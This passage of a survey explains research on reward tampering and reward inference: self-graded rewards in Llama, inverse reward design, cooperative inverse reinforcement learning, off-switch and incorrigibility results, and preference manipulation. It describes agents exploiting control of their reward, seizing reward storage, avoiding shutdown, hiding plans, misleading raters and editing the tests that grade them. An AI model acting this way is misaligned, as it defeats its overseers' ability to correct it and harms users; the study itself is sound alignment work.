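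When the self-assigned grade was the reward, Llama's reward for one-sentence news summaries rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy, measured by overlap with a reference summary, was about 0.05. Training on the external check instead gave an accuracy of about 0.20. Grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they counted as reward and by 0.55 when they didn't, so much of the gap was ordinary overconfidence. When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, a task with clear right answers, the gap was only about 0.20 even when the grade was the reward. The experiment gave the models control of their reward, so it shows that training leads models to exploit such control, but not that they would seek it.

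*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a much more capable agent would look for ways to influence its reward. An agent that understood where its reward was stored could get the most reward by taking control of that storage. It would also have reason to avoid being shut down and to hide its plan until the plan could succeed. This argument assumes that training produces an agent that pursues the reward itself, rather than the tasks it was rewarded for.

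### Treating the written reward as evidence

Other researchers have tried to make the agent uncertain about its objective from the start. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted, but only in the situations the designer had in mind.

Let w̃ be the written reward and w a candidate for the true one. The method assumes that

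P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(βV),

where V is the average value, by the true reward w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. A designer is therefore more likely to write a reward that works well there, and β measures how reliably they do so. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w) P(w).

In one example, a robot has to reach a target and stay off the grass. The designer never thought of lava, and the training environment contains none. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour in that environment, so the agent can't work out from the written reward which one the designer meant.

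Suppose the agent believes there is a 10 per cent chance that crossing lava loses 10 points and a 90 per cent chance that it loses nothing. A direct route through lava is worth 8 points before any penalty, and a detour is worth 6. The direct route is worth 7 on average, so an agent that maximises the average still drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the agent plan for the worst plausible reward. The direct route is then worth −2, so the agent takes the detour.

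In simulated maps where 5 per cent of the squares were lava, this agent entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. This was also true when it had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. All methods did worse when the written reward relied on a classifier that could recognise only grass, dirt and targets, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

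The agent can't tamper with this evidence, because the designer wrote it before the agent acted. But planning for the worst case also makes the agent avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The method works only if the true reward is among the candidates and the designer's reward works reasonably well in training. The researchers chose the designer's rewards themselves, so the tests don't show whether real designers would write rewards that work that well. Many participants in the Hungry Thirsty study did not.

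### A person who knows the objective

A written reward is a single piece of evidence of what a person wants, but the person can keep providing more. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward. Only the person knows the parameter θ that determines this reward. The robot starts with a probability for each value of θ and updates these probabilities by watching what the person does.

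This changes the incentive in the job example, because the robot now earns what the job is really worth to the person, whatever the person says. If its model of people is right, it can work out that a steered answer contains no information and that steering is worth only 3.

The person also has a reason to teach the robot. In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, a person who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that the person prefers staples and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

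Older methods assume that people demonstrate a task as efficiently as they can, which would make the robot misread a person who is trying to teach it. In simulated navigation with 500 different reward parameters and a program playing the person, demonstrations chosen to teach gave the robot a better estimate of the reward than efficient ones. The researchers note that their solution assumes the person and the robot can agree on their strategies beforehand, which isn't feasible in practice.

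*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies similar reasoning to shutdown. A robot that allows for error in its estimate of a person's utility can have a reason to let that person switch it off.

### When the model of the person is wrong

The main objection to both proposals is that they need a correct model of how people's words and actions give evidence about the true reward. The agent can't learn this model from data because it never observes the true reward. As Everitt and colleagues explain, the designer has to supply it.

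Suppose the agent in the job example has a model in which leading questions don't affect people's answers. It then has no incentive to manipulate the person. But if it happens to ask a leading question, it will hear "A", believe it and arrange job A, which may be the wrong job. Even with no penalty for the wording, this is worth 5 on average instead of 7.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that such errors can also remove the reason to obey a shutdown command. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10 per cent of cases, a programming error turns the minus sign in the robot's reward function into a plus. The faulty robot then prefers the risky action for both values of θ, so nothing the person says about θ can change its choice. When θ is 1, it loses 50. This happens in 5 per cent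 of cases and lowers the average outcome by 2.5. The other 95 per cent can add at most 1.9, so the average is negative.

An off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help, for the same reason. A switch that the robot is hard-coded to obey raises the average to 0.9, unless the robot can avoid situations where the switch works. Uncertainty about θ protects people only against errors that the robot's model allows for, and this model didn't allow for an error in the formula.

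Wrong assumptions about people can be just as damaging. *Human irrationality (2021)* found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality hurt reward inference much more than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a nearby reward because they haven't considered a larger one further away. A robot that expects only random mistakes infers that the nearby reward is almost as good. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference (2021)* considers robots with wrong assumptions about which options a person had. In the most extreme case, the robot infers the opposite of the true reward.

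Researchers disagree about how much errors in the model of human behaviour generally affect the inferred reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) agree that small biases can cause large errors if an adversary chooses them. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so better models of people would give better rewards. Whether real human errors satisfy those assumptions is an empirical question.

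Others have tried to relax the cooperative game's requirements. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a faster way to solve the game that also allows for people who aren't perfectly rational. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) argues that a robot that expects people to teach responds more to their cues, even if its model of them is inaccurate. This responsiveness would make the robot easier to correct, although the paper's exact solution covers only problems in which the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step.

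*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who interact many times. It gives algorithms that guarantee about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the value of the best joint strategy, minus a loss per round that shrinks over time, and proves that a better guarantee is computationally intractable. These results make the game easier to solve, but they do not resolve the objection about wrong models, because the person also has to follow a suitable algorithm.

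### People whose preferences change

All of these proposals treat the person's objective as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, a user who doesn't want to see them. The first one is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, to whom every later one is worth +100. Over three or more steps, a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will therefore convert him.

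Using Bob's initial preferences throughout would prevent this, but if he were already a conspiracy theorist, the system would work to keep him one. Retraining the reward model might not help, because he would express the same preference again. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. One objective allows the system to act only in ways that every version of Bob would prefer to inaction, so in this example it does nothing.

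An uninfluenceable learning process prevents the agent from gaining by distorting the evidence about what Bob wants. But when the agent can change what Bob wants, somebody still has to decide which of his preferences count.

### Policies trained separately from the reward

Text2Reward, Eureka and ICPL train each policy on fixed reward code, which a separate program revises afterwards. This satisfies some of the conditions for avoiding tampering. The simulated robot can't access its own reward code, and its training gives it no incentive to manipulate the revision, because it gets no reward for how its behaviour affects the next version.

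But the feedback still depends on what the policy does, and a person may choose a video that makes the behaviour look better than it is. Over several rounds, the search can favour misleading behaviour even when no policy has an incentive to mislead. Eureka's fixed fitness score doesn't depend on how a video looks to a person, though a policy can still exploit what the score leaves out.

The language model that writes the code isn't trained on the results either. If a developer did train it to produce rewards that get good feedback, the model and the policies would together form a system that scores higher by influencing the source of that feedback, and the incentive to rig would return.

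Training on human comparisons is less clear-cut, because the reward model and the policy change together. The usual algorithms train the policy to score higher on the current reward model and do not reward it for influencing the next one, which resembles planning with the current reward. Everitt and colleagues analysed agents that learn during deployment. They expect their results to carry over in some form when data collection and training are separate, but they did not analyse that case.

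An agent can influence how it is judged when the judge is part of its environment. During a conversation, a chatbot can influence the user who will rate it, and a web agent's judge may read the agent's own claim of success. A coding agent may also be able to edit the tests that grade it, which a robot in a simulator can't do.

None of these systems meets the condition that the model of human evidence is correct. Christiano and colleagues, for example, allowed for people making random mistakes, but not for a camera angle that misleads them the same way each time.
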